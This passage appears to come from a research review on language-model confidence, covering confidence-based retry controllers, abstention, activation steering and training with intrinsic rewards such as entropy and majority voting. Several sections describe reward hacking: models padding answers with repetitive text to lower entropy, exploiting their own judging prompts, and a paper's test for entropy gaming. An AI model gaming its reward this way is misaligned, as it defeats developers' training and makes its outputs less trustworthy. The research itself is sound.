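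Accuracy generally rose with both scores. The after-solving score had an AUROC of at least 0.60 for every model, including 0.745 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.873 for GPT-OSS. The before-solving score was close to chance for Gemma 4, at 0.534. Trinity's AUROC is unreliable because the model solved only four of the 100 problems.

Cao and colleagues tested whether models work harder when in doubt by comparing each model's average reasoning length on the 30% of problems it gave the lowest confidence scores and the 30% it gave the highest. They found no consistent pattern. Claude models often wrote shorter traces when they were confident, as one would expect if they put more effort into doubtful problems, but several open-weight models wrote longer ones. Averages over 30 problems are noisy, and a score given after solving can't have guided reasoning that was already complete. A long, difficult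 attempt may also have lowered that score.

Even a clear link between doubt and length would be hard to interpret, because harder problems take more steps. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that models wrote more reasoning tokens on items that took people longer, after adjusting for item length. That could happen without the models monitoring their own doubt. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing a model's effort setting barely affected how much it wrote on arithmetic, and that training seems largely to determine how the model divides reasoning among problems. Extra length isn't reliably useful either, since *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) also found that longer responses tend to be less accurate.

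### A controller outside the model

Cao and colleagues therefore built a program that acts on the two scores:

1. Collect both scores on 100 problems with known answers, none of which appear in the later tests. Fit a rule that converts a pair of scores into a probability that the answer is right.
2. For a new problem, ask the model for its feeling of knowing.
3. Have it solve the problem, score its answer and explain the score in a sentence or two.
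4. Stop if the rule trusts the answer. Otherwise ask for another attempt, up to four in all. The model sees its earlier answers, scores and stated doubts, but not its earlier reasoning, and the prompt tells it to try a different method.
5. If there are several attempts, show their answers and reasoning in random order to a fresh session of the model. This selector must choose one existing attempt, and it does not see the confidence scores.

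In one example, the model had to find the resistance of a 20-resistor network from a diagram. It misread the layout, answered 4R and scored that answer 0.72. The program asked for another attempt, and this time the model recounted the network's cells and got the correct answer, 2R. Hiding the earlier reasoning is meant to keep the model from building on the same misreading.

The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,859 questions from three benchmarks: HLE-Verified (expert-level questions), LiveCodeBench (programming) and R-Bench-V (problems with images).

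| Method | Accuracy | Average attempts | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | $0.29 |
| Model criticises and revises its answer | 52.4% | 1.5 | $0.45 |
| Program prolongs reasoning with "Wait" | 51.5% | 1.0 | $0.67 |
| Four attempts, separate scoring model chooses | 49.8% | 4.0 | $1.32 |
| Four attempts, language model combines them | 53.7% | 4.0 | $1.42 |
| Controller | 56.9% | 2.4 | $0.78 |

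The controller was more accurate than the methods that make four attempts, and it cost little more than half as much. It added 8.6 points for an extra 49 cents. Self-criticism improved accuracy more per dollar, adding about four points for an extra 16 cents.

The result may not extend to other models. Cao and colleagues tested the controller only with Sonnet 4.6, which was also the only one of the nine models whose scores met all of the study's standards for discrimination and calibration.

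### Which question to retry and which attempt to keep

The selector does not receive the scores because they vary much more between problems than between attempts at the same problem. The after-solving score had a standard deviation of 0.270 across problems, while the median standard deviation within a problem was 0.048. Like entropy and early probes, the scores can therefore help in choosing which problems to retry but are little help in choosing which attempt to keep.

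Even a small difference in score could help identify the right attempt, so selecting attempts by score is a better test. On a sample of 100 test questions, keeping the highest-scoring of four attempts gave 44.0% accuracy, the same as a single attempt.

The scores worked better as a guide to which questions need another attempt. The controller raised accuracy from 16% to 42% on questions where the first attempt had a low score, and from 36% to 55% where it had a medium score. Accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, where the first attempt had a high score.

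These gains don't show how much the confidence signal contributed, because extra attempts help most on questions the model usually gets wrong, however a program finds them. Cao and colleagues tested this on the same 100 questions by removing parts of the system:

| Version | Accuracy | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 44.0% | 1.0 |
| Full controller | 47.0% | 2.58 |
| Random retries, same number of attempts | 45.7% | 2.58 |
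| After-solving score only | 45.0% | 2.83 |
| Before-solving score only | 42.0% | 3.06 |
| Retries that see the earlier reasoning | 40.0% | 3.09 |

Random retries account for 1.7 points of the three-point gain, leaving 1.3 points for choosing which questions to retry. The 95% interval for the full controller runs from 37% to 57%, so the ablations can't establish that the confidence signal improves accuracy. They give better evidence that the signal identifies answers worth keeping. When the controller stopped after one attempt, its answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the program stopped at random.

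The full test didn't compare the controller with random retries. The closest comparison is with a method that combines four attempts at every question, which the controller beat by 3.2 points. At least one attempt was right on 62.2% of questions with the controller and 60.5% with four attempts, so about half of the advantage came from producing a right answer more often and the rest from choosing better among the attempts. But the controller's retries also included feedback, and its selector worked differently, so the advantage can't be credited to the confidence signal alone.

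The results for HLE-Verified are also puzzling. Accuracy rose by 12 points, although the controller averaged only 1.4 attempts per question. With that average, at most 40% of the questions could have been retried, and only about 13% if most retries continued to the limit of four attempts. Either the reported average is too low, or the first attempts were better than ordinary single attempts, perhaps because the prompt was different.

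### Declining when mistakes are expensive

Abstaining is a simpler form of control than retrying. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. A model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident when the penalty is ten points, and at least 99% confident when it is 100 points.

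The models kept answering almost every question. On very hard expert questions with penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, but only 26% of its decisions matched the best policy given its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Every model's penalty-adjusted score rose when an outside rule applied the best policy for when to answer and when to decline. GPT-5-mini's score rose from −0.537 to −0.087. These gains are weaker evidence of useful self-knowledge than they seem, because much of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. Declining every question would have scored zero, better than any of the ten models scored even with the outside rule.

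*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar gap on constructed tasks. Telling 16 models how well they did in each subject did not reduce their rate of confident failure (0.600 before, 0.605 after), while a program that sent tasks in their weak subjects elsewhere cut it to 0.143. That fall is almost automatic, because the measure counts only tasks in weak subjects that the model attempted alone. Overall success is a fairer measure because it includes mistakes by whoever receives the task, and it rose from 37% to 48% with a helper that was right half the time.

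The strongest evidence that models act on their confidence comes from *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options, then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option. The model's confidence in the first round, computed from token probabilities, predicted whether it abstained in the second far better than question difficulty did.

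They then altered Gemma 3 27B's activations as it answered new questions. They subtracted its average activations on low-confidence questions from those on high-confidence questions, and either added or subtracted the resulting direction. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. However, they had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction may partly represent the choice to abstain. That would make its effect on abstention less surprising.

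GPT-4o also made poor use of the information in its token probabilities. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. On a separate set of questions, its token probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If they did so equally well here, and the confidence scores for right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve, abstaining on the least confident 56.6% would have raised accuracy on the rest to about 94%.

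The prompts help explain why abstention was common in this experiment and rare in the one with penalties. Kumaran and colleagues listed abstention as a numbered option and falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer. In a later test they stated the confidence threshold outright, whereas a model facing a penalty has to work it out. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but Gemma's abstention rate hardly changed until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

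The doubts that predict a model's actions may not be the ones that best predict its errors. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence, then separately showed them each answer and let them submit or withdraw it. Confidence stated on a ten-level scale predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the difference was 0.018. After Kumaran removed what stated confidence shared with token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the decision but was almost useless for predicting correctness. Models can therefore act consistently with the confidence they state and still withdraw correct answers.

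### One sentence of doubt

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested what a model does when its own reasoning contains an expression of doubt. They gave nine open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families a search or retrieval tool and questions that require combining facts. They let each model reason, cut the trace just before its end, and added either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then continued and either answered or called the tool. The two versions were identical up to the added sentence.

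Sensitivity is the share of problems on which the model calls the tool after the sentence of doubt, minus the share after the sentence of confidence. Gemma4-E4B called the tool on 79.9% of one set of problems after doubt and 13.4% after confidence, a sensitivity of 66.5 points. The median over nine models and two question sets was 20.6 points. Cutting the trace and restarting it without a new sentence changed tool use by a median of 0.3 points.

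Targeting measures whether the sentence changes the right decisions. A change from the model's original decision is well targeted if the model switches to the tool on a problem it fails unaided, or to its own answer on a problem it solves. The median share of well-targeted changes was 42%, which should be compared with chance, and chance depends on how often the original decisions were wrong. Suppose a model planned to answer 100 problems itself and can solve 70 of them. If doubt makes it switch to the tool on 20 at random, about six of those switches, or 30%, will be well targeted. If eight of the 20 are well targeted instead, the share is 40%, a lift of 10 points over chance.

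| Model and questions | Sensitivity (points) | Well targeted | Expected by chance | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 14.0 | 58.2% | 39.4% | 18.8 |
| Gemma4-31B, StrategyQA | 17.3 | 44.1% | 33.0% | 11.1 |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 66.5 | 29.1% | 29.5% | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MuSiQue | 66.8 | 28.7% | 24.1% | 4.6 |

The median lift across the nine models was 2 points. Of the 18 combinations of model and question set, the lift was reliably above zero in five and reliably below zero in one.

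The test's design partly explains a low lift. The added sentence is the same for every problem, so it contains no information about which ones the model will fail. Lift can only come from the model following the sentence on some problems and overriding it on others, so a model that always follows it has zero lift, even though its sensitivity is the highest possible.

The models had some information about which problems they would fail. With no added sentence, they called the tool more often on problems they failed unaided in 17 of the 18 cases, though the median difference was only 5.6 points. The effort of writing a search query was not the main obstacle to calling the tool. When Saxena and Upadhyay replaced it with a free expert that the prompt described as always correct, models still answered between 19% and 96% of the problems themselves. Of the problems they answered themselves, between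 11% and 45% were ones they had failed unaided.

The experiment shows that words of doubt in a trace can cause a model to call a tool. It can't show that the model would write such words when it is likely to be wrong, or that its naturally occurring doubts have the same effect. Attributing the doubt to an expert also increased tool use, though usually by less, so the effect isn't specific to self-assessment. The researchers never ran the tool, so they couldn't measure whether using it would have corrected the model's answer.

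## Confidence and agreement as training rewards

Since 2025, several research groups have trained models by rewarding them for being certain or for agreeing with themselves, without telling them which answers are right. Unlike the rewards for accurate confidence that Damani and colleagues used, these rewards increase simply because the model becomes more certain.

### Training with an answer key

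The new methods modify reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, describe a widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization):

1. Sample a group of attempts at a problem.
2. Give each attempt a reward r, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
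3. Compute each attempt's advantage, (r − group average) / (group standard deviation).
4. Adjust the network to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If the attempts are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference model, typically the one it started from.

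The last two steps don't depend on where the rewards come from, so a number computed from the model's own output can replace the checker's result.

### Replacing the answer key

Researchers call such numbers intrinsic rewards. The table gives three of them for an attempt of T tokens, where V is the size of the vocabulary.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(t) |
| Self-certainty | −(1/(T × V)) Σ Σ ln(V × p(v)), summed over positions and vocabulary |
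| Majority answer | 1 if the attempt gives the group's most common answer, otherwise 0 |

Suppose a model answers 36 in five of eight attempts and 42 in the other three. The majority reward goes to the five attempts that gave 36, even if the right answer is 42.

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used negative entropy as the only reward, and their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on 60,000 labelled examples. RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also rewards low token entropy. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* reports that lowering semantic entropy, the entropy of answers grouped by meaning, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%.

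*TTRL* (2025) introduced the majority reward for test-time training. The method samples 64 responses to each benchmark question, takes the majority answer as provisionally correct and trains the model on 32 of the responses. It then tests the model on the same questions, which the model has practised on without seeing the answer key.

Intuitor, from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and compared three rewards:

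| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | CRUXEval (reasoning about code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Answer key | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

On mathematics, the majority reward did almost as well as the answer key. Self-certainty did slightly worse there but much better on code.

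These gains are weaker evidence than they appear that confidence identifies good reasoning. Intuitor raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but that model had been producing repetitive text, and much of the training's effect was to make it write coherent solutions. Training for higher entropy, the opposite objective, can also help. Tianle Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* discusses a 27.4% improvement on MATH500 from an entropy term alone, with no reward for answers. Peize Ding (2026) notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that even random rewards can help some base models.

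Leaked test questions could explain some of these gains, since a model that saw a benchmark during pretraining may need only a little more training to recall it. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* addresses this by pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on data carefully cleaned of test questions. About ten updates on a single unlabelled example still improved the model's mathematics, logic and coding. Such brief training can hardly teach a model mathematics, so it probably made existing abilities easier to use.

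### How agreement reinforces itself

In March 2026, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what the majority reward does to a single problem. In each round, the training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model, current model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the current ones, and β sets the cost of moving. The best new model has a known form. It multiplies the probability of each trace by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Traces that reach the majority answer have r = 1, so their probability grows by a factor of exp(1/β) before rescaling. All other traces have r = 0 and a factor of 1. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then

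p(new) = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

Dividing p(new) by 1 − p(new) gives the odds, which follow a simpler rule:

odds(new) = exp(1/β) × odds(old)

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds by 2.718. An answer that starts at 40% has odds of 0.667, which become 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4 over three rounds. Its probability therefore rises to 64%, 83% and 93%, whether or not the answer is right.

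He and colleagues call this sharpening, and it can improve accuracy without adding knowledge. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60% of problems, but a single attempt is right only 50% of the time. Pushing the model towards its most common answer on every problem could raise single-attempt accuracy to 60%, but no higher, and majority voting would then add nothing. Sharpening also preserves the relative probabilities of all traces that reach the majority answer, so it strengthens a lucky guess by the same factor as a sound derivation.

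The theorem in the paper states that the majority answer's probability converges to 1. In the main text it assumes only that the majority answer stays the same and that its probability rises in every round. Those conditions aren't enough, because a probability could rise from 40% to 45%, 47.5% and 48.75%, halving its steps for ever, and never pass 50%. The proof in the appendix uses a stronger condition: every update must cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the idealised result. Near the end, an update that covers a fraction f multiplies the remaining gap by

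1 − f × (1 − exp(−1/β))

With β = 1, a full update leaves 37% of the gap, while an update that covers a tenth of the distance leaves 94%. Repeating either update eventually shrinks the gap to zero, but the theorem's convergence rate, exp(−1/β), holds only for full updates.

The derivation also measures drift from the current model, so the penalty resets every round, but Zhao and colleagues measure drift from the initial model. Under that definition, with β = 1, the 40% answer would settle at 64%. In practice the penalty is too weak for this to matter, because they set β to 0.005, which would allow the odds to grow by a factor of exp(200).

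To check their assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per step. The leading answer never changed, and its share of the attempts rose over 50 steps from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%. Their ordinary runs used eight attempts, which makes the vote much less stable. The lowest starting share among the four problems was 6.64%, and an answer with that share would be missing from 58% of groups of eight. On problems like that, the answer that training reinforces may depend on chance.

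The theorem covers only the majority reward. For most other rewards, He and colleagues sketch a proof, and they say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. Their claim that all intrinsic rewards sharpen the model therefore rests partly on experiments.

Better voting can fix only some of the errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish errors caused by a small sample missing the model's most probable answer from errors caused by that answer being wrong. Their method updates the model more cautiously, which can limit the damage from small samples, and it matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests. But they argue that it is generally impossible to identify the cases where the most probable answer is wrong without outside supervision. *MS-TTRL* (2026) observes that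 most successors to TTRL still depend on how often an answer appears. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer is and how often it changes. These statistics can flag an unstable vote but would miss a stable vote for a wrong answer.

### Early gains and later collapse

In their main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training with the majority reward worked as well as training with the answer key, or better. Then accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising, because the model's repeated attempts at a problem increasingly agreed on a wrong answer.

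Researchers tested five intrinsic rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the strength of the drift penalty and the number of attempts. Nearly every setting eventually failed. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

The rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
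| Majority answer, self-certainty | Slow decline, with no collapse during the first pass through the data |
| Probability of the whole response | Very short answers |
| Average token entropy or log-probability | Repetitive text |

Rewarding a response's total probability favors short answers because each added token usually lowers the total. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token response has a total probability of 0.37, and a 1,000-token response has one of 0.00004. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but a model can then raise its reward by padding a response with repetitive text, which lowers the average entropy.

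He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but one of the models they compared did not collapse during the experiment. They measured reward accuracy, the share of attempts for which the majority vote and the answer key give the same reward. It dropped to nearly zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B but stayed above 80% throughout for a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size, also from the Qwen family. The DeepSeek model might have collapsed in a longer run, but the experiment doesn't show that.

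To see how training affects answers to individual problems, they trained the model on 25 MATH500 problems one at a time, rewarding average log-probability. On 22 of them, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The result depended largely on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually right.

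Training on one problem also changed the model's answers to others. The researchers chose six problems where the highest-reward attempt was mostly wrong, trained on each separately and tracked the answers to two unseen problems. Both answers changed from wrong to right. However, these were the same two problems that the model had learned to answer correctly when trained on them directly. The model could evidently reach those answers easily, so the test is weak evidence of how often such transfer occurs.

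### Small datasets and the collapse step

Collapse depended strongly on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 problems each. Runs with 128 or fewer problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more consistently collapsed. Repetition can't be the cause, because the model trained on each problem 600 times in the stable 32-problem setting and only about once in the 16,384-problem setting, which collapsed.

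The same pattern makes test-time training safer than training on a large collection of problems. The majority reward raised accuracy on the 40 problems of a 2023 American mathematics contest, and accuracy then held steady. The reward also raised scores on AIME 2024.

In a more extreme test, He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the model's most common answer was usually wrong. After 100 training steps, the majority vote was wrong on all 32, but the model's scores on other competition problems had risen. The model can't have improved by learning the right answers to the training problems, because the reward never favoured them. It may have learned the expected answer format, which He and colleagues cite as one explanation for early gains from intrinsic rewards.

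The researchers also propose using the collapse step, the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, as a diagnostic. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later generally improved more from training with an answer key. Running all seven to collapse took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary training, so a developer could use the test to choose a base model with less computation.

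The test requires known answers, although He and colleagues say it doesn't. The training can run without them, but seeing when collapse occurs requires measuring reward accuracy, which compares the majority reward with the answer key's reward. The evidence that the test is predictive is also weaker than it would seem from the seven models tested. In the fast version of the test, three models collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and the other four between steps 112 and 195, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between these two groups.

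### Why more problems can cause collapse

The sharpening theorem considers each problem separately, so it can't explain why adding problems is dangerous. In October 2026, Ding proposed an explanation based on the parameters that problems share.

In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers, + and −. The probability of + is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z is a score. With three attempts per update and the majority reward, the average push on z is

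F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each problem moves towards the answer it already favours. Ding then splits the score of problem i into a part of its own and a part that all problems share:

z(i) = u(i) + λv

The shared part v could be a preference for a certain format, short answers or a particular number, and λ is its strength. With N problems and learning rate η, the average change in each score is

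change in z(i) = (η/N) × F(z(i)) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

With N problems, each receives only 1/N of the training, so its own sharpening slows as N grows. The shared term doesn't slow, because every problem contributes to it.

If half the problems favour + and half favour −, the average push is zero. But while the model is still undecided, with p between 0.21 and 0.79, a small shift towards + strengthens the push on problems that favour + and weakens the opposite push on the others. The shift therefore reinforces itself until the problems leave that range. With more problems, the model sharpens more slowly on each one, so the shift has more time to grow.

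For problems that all start with the same confidence, Ding calculates that a small shift grows by a factor of exp(Λ), where

Λ = λ² × N × ln(F at the edge of the range / F at the start)

With λ = 0.1 and a model that begins 62% sure of its preferred answers, the logarithm is 0.514, so the shift grows by a factor of 1.7 with 100 problems and about 170 with 1,000. If the shift grows large enough, it reverses the preference on problems where the model had favoured the other answer, and the model gives the same answer to every problem.

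Simulations supported this account. The most common answer was initially right on 80% of problems. Above a critical number of problems, agreement rose to almost 100% while accuracy fell to 50%. With the settings above, the critical number was about 536. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered it from 5,750 to 60, close to the predicted dependence on λ². Models that started outside the undecided range never collapsed.

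Ding also trained a small Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained it briefly with answers, then continued with the majority reward alone. Collapse became more common as the number of problems or the sampling temperature increased.

A second version of the network removed the shared preference. It processed each input twice, once with the two halves exchanged, and subtracted one score from the other, so any constant bias towards + cancelled out. This version never collapsed until a shared bias was added back. With a strong enough bias, nearly every run failed. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a small network.

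Predicting which runs would collapse was harder. Ding measured the shared and separate effects in each network before the reinforcement learning and used them in the simulation. The resulting forecasts ranked runs well by their chance of collapse (AUROC 0.87). But with a 50% cutoff for predicting collapse, they were correct in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network predicted to be safe under the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. The measured effects can change during training, but this did not explain all the errors.

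Rewarding the network for a balanced mix of answers stopped it from giving the same answer to every input, but accuracy still fell to chance as the network settled on a different rule unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model. The theory fits He and colleagues' finding about dataset size, but it is still unknown whether the same mechanism caused the collapses they observed.

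### Rewards from outside the model

For long training, He and colleagues prefer checks that don't depend on the model's confidence. Examples are test suites, proof checkers and numerical tests of a proposed integral. Confidence doesn't help a wrong answer pass these checks, but they can be incomplete. For example, a wrong program may pass a weak set of tests.

One example is Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value. Making 34 from 4, 6 and 7 takes some searching, but checking 4 × 7 + 6 is easy. Qwen models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters proposed solutions and judged them with a separate prompt, and the verdict was used as the reward. Training with this reward worked much better than rewarding average log-probability. The accuracy of an instruction-tuned 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

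He and colleagues class this as an external reward, but the model judges its own output, so the method is a form of self-assessment on a task where checking is easy. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own judgements, then recovered and stayed above 50%. The base version of the smaller model succeeded with only one of two judging prompts.

### Adding entropy to a checked answer

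Some methods keep the answer key and use entropy only to rank the right answers. *ERR+* rewards drops in token entropy. For a thinking phase of T tokens, the bonus is

ERR = Σ max(H(t−1) − H(t) − 0.01, 0) / ln(T + 1)

A right answer receives a reward of 1 + 0.3 × ERR, capped at 1.5, and a wrong one receives at most 0.1. A second phase of training rewards responses that are shorter than others to the same problem.

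In the paper's main table, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with the paper's method averages 68.4% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 64.2% for ordinary GRPO, and its responses are a quarter shorter. The 68.4% comes from the best of four runs, and the average across all four was 66.1%. If the GRPO figure comes from a single run, it is fairer to compare it with that average, which gives a gain of about two points.

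The bonus may have contributed little. On GSM8K, the rewarded drops added up to about 281 nats in an average trace of 1,612 tokens, which gives 0.3 × ERR = 11.4, but the cap allows a bonus of only 0.5. Under the published formula, nearly every right answer would therefore earn the maximum reward of 1.5, and GRPO would have no basis for favoring one right answer over another. But changing the bonus's length adjustment greatly altered the results, so the code may not follow the formula exactly.

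*ERR+* also includes a test for reward hacking, in which a model would raise its entropy just to lower it again. The test checks whether total rises in entropy grow relative to total drops. The rises can't outgrow the drops by much, because the difference between the two totals is the final entropy minus the starting entropy, which is a few nats at most. The number of switches between rising and falling fell from 1,013 to 610 per trace, but the traces were also shorter, and the rate per token was about the same, 0.44 before and 0.46 after.

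*ETR* measures entropy once per reasoning step and rewards a downward trend. Simply adding up the changes would give the first value minus the last, whatever happened in between. *ETR* instead keeps a running trend S and adds up its values:

S(t) = 0.9 × S(t−1) + H(t−1) − H(t)

Early drops then count for more because they raise every later value of S. In a ten-step trace, a drop at the second step counts about six times as much as the same drop at the last step. Only correct answers receive this bonus, and wrong answers earn −1.

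The ablations show how much the answer key matters. The table gives averages over four benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 58.1% |
| Right answers plus entropy trend (*ETR*) | 68.0% |
| Right answers plus first-minus-last entropy | 63.4% |
| Entropy trend alone | 49.2% |

*ETR* also shortened responses from 8,500 tokens to 2,800. Training on the trend reward without the answer key cut responses to about 700 tokens and left the model less accurate than before training. A competing method, PEAR, was more accurate (69.8%) but used 5,100 tokens, so the main advantage of *ETR* on this model is shorter responses.

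### Confidence after training on confidence

A model that learns to maximise a confidence signal is likely to show high confidence whether it is right or wrong. The sharpening formula shows how this makes agreement between attempts less useful for detecting errors. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on one problem, where it appears in 70% of attempts, and wrong on another, where it appears in 40%. The table tracks both problems through idealised updates with β = 1 and gives the chance that eight attempts all produce that answer.

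| Rounds of training | Right answer: share | All eight agree | Wrong answer: share | All eight agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 6% | 40% | 0.07% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% | 93% | 56% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99% | 99.6% | 97% |

The right answer always keeps the larger share, so with unlimited samples, agreement would rank the two problems as well as before. With eight samples, the two problems soon look the same. Calibration also gets worse, because the wrong answer's share rises from 40% to almost 100% while the answer is still wrong.

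Experiments by He and colleagues come close to this end state. Agreement rose to nearly 100% in two runs, one with 32 randomly chosen problems and the other with 32 problems selected because the majority answer was wrong. Most answers were right in the first run, but the majority answer was wrong every time in the second, so agreement alone could not distinguish the two. In another test, the researchers updated the model 1,024 times using votes from a single round of sampling. The majority reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three competition sets fell to zero.

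Damani and colleagues found that training with an answer key, using a right-or-wrong reward, can also weaken confidence signals. But in He and colleagues' comparison, rewarding answers that matched the majority lowered token entropy faster than rewarding answers that matched the key.

Rewarding falling entropy could also make it a weaker sign that an answer is right. Before training with *ETR*, entropy tended to rise or stay level over a trace, and afterwards it tended to fall. *ETR* gives the bonus only to right answers, but a model may learn to produce falling entropy on every problem.

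Developers who want to use a signal to decide when a model should abstain or retry therefore have good reason to keep it out of the reward, or at least to retest it on problems with known answers after training.
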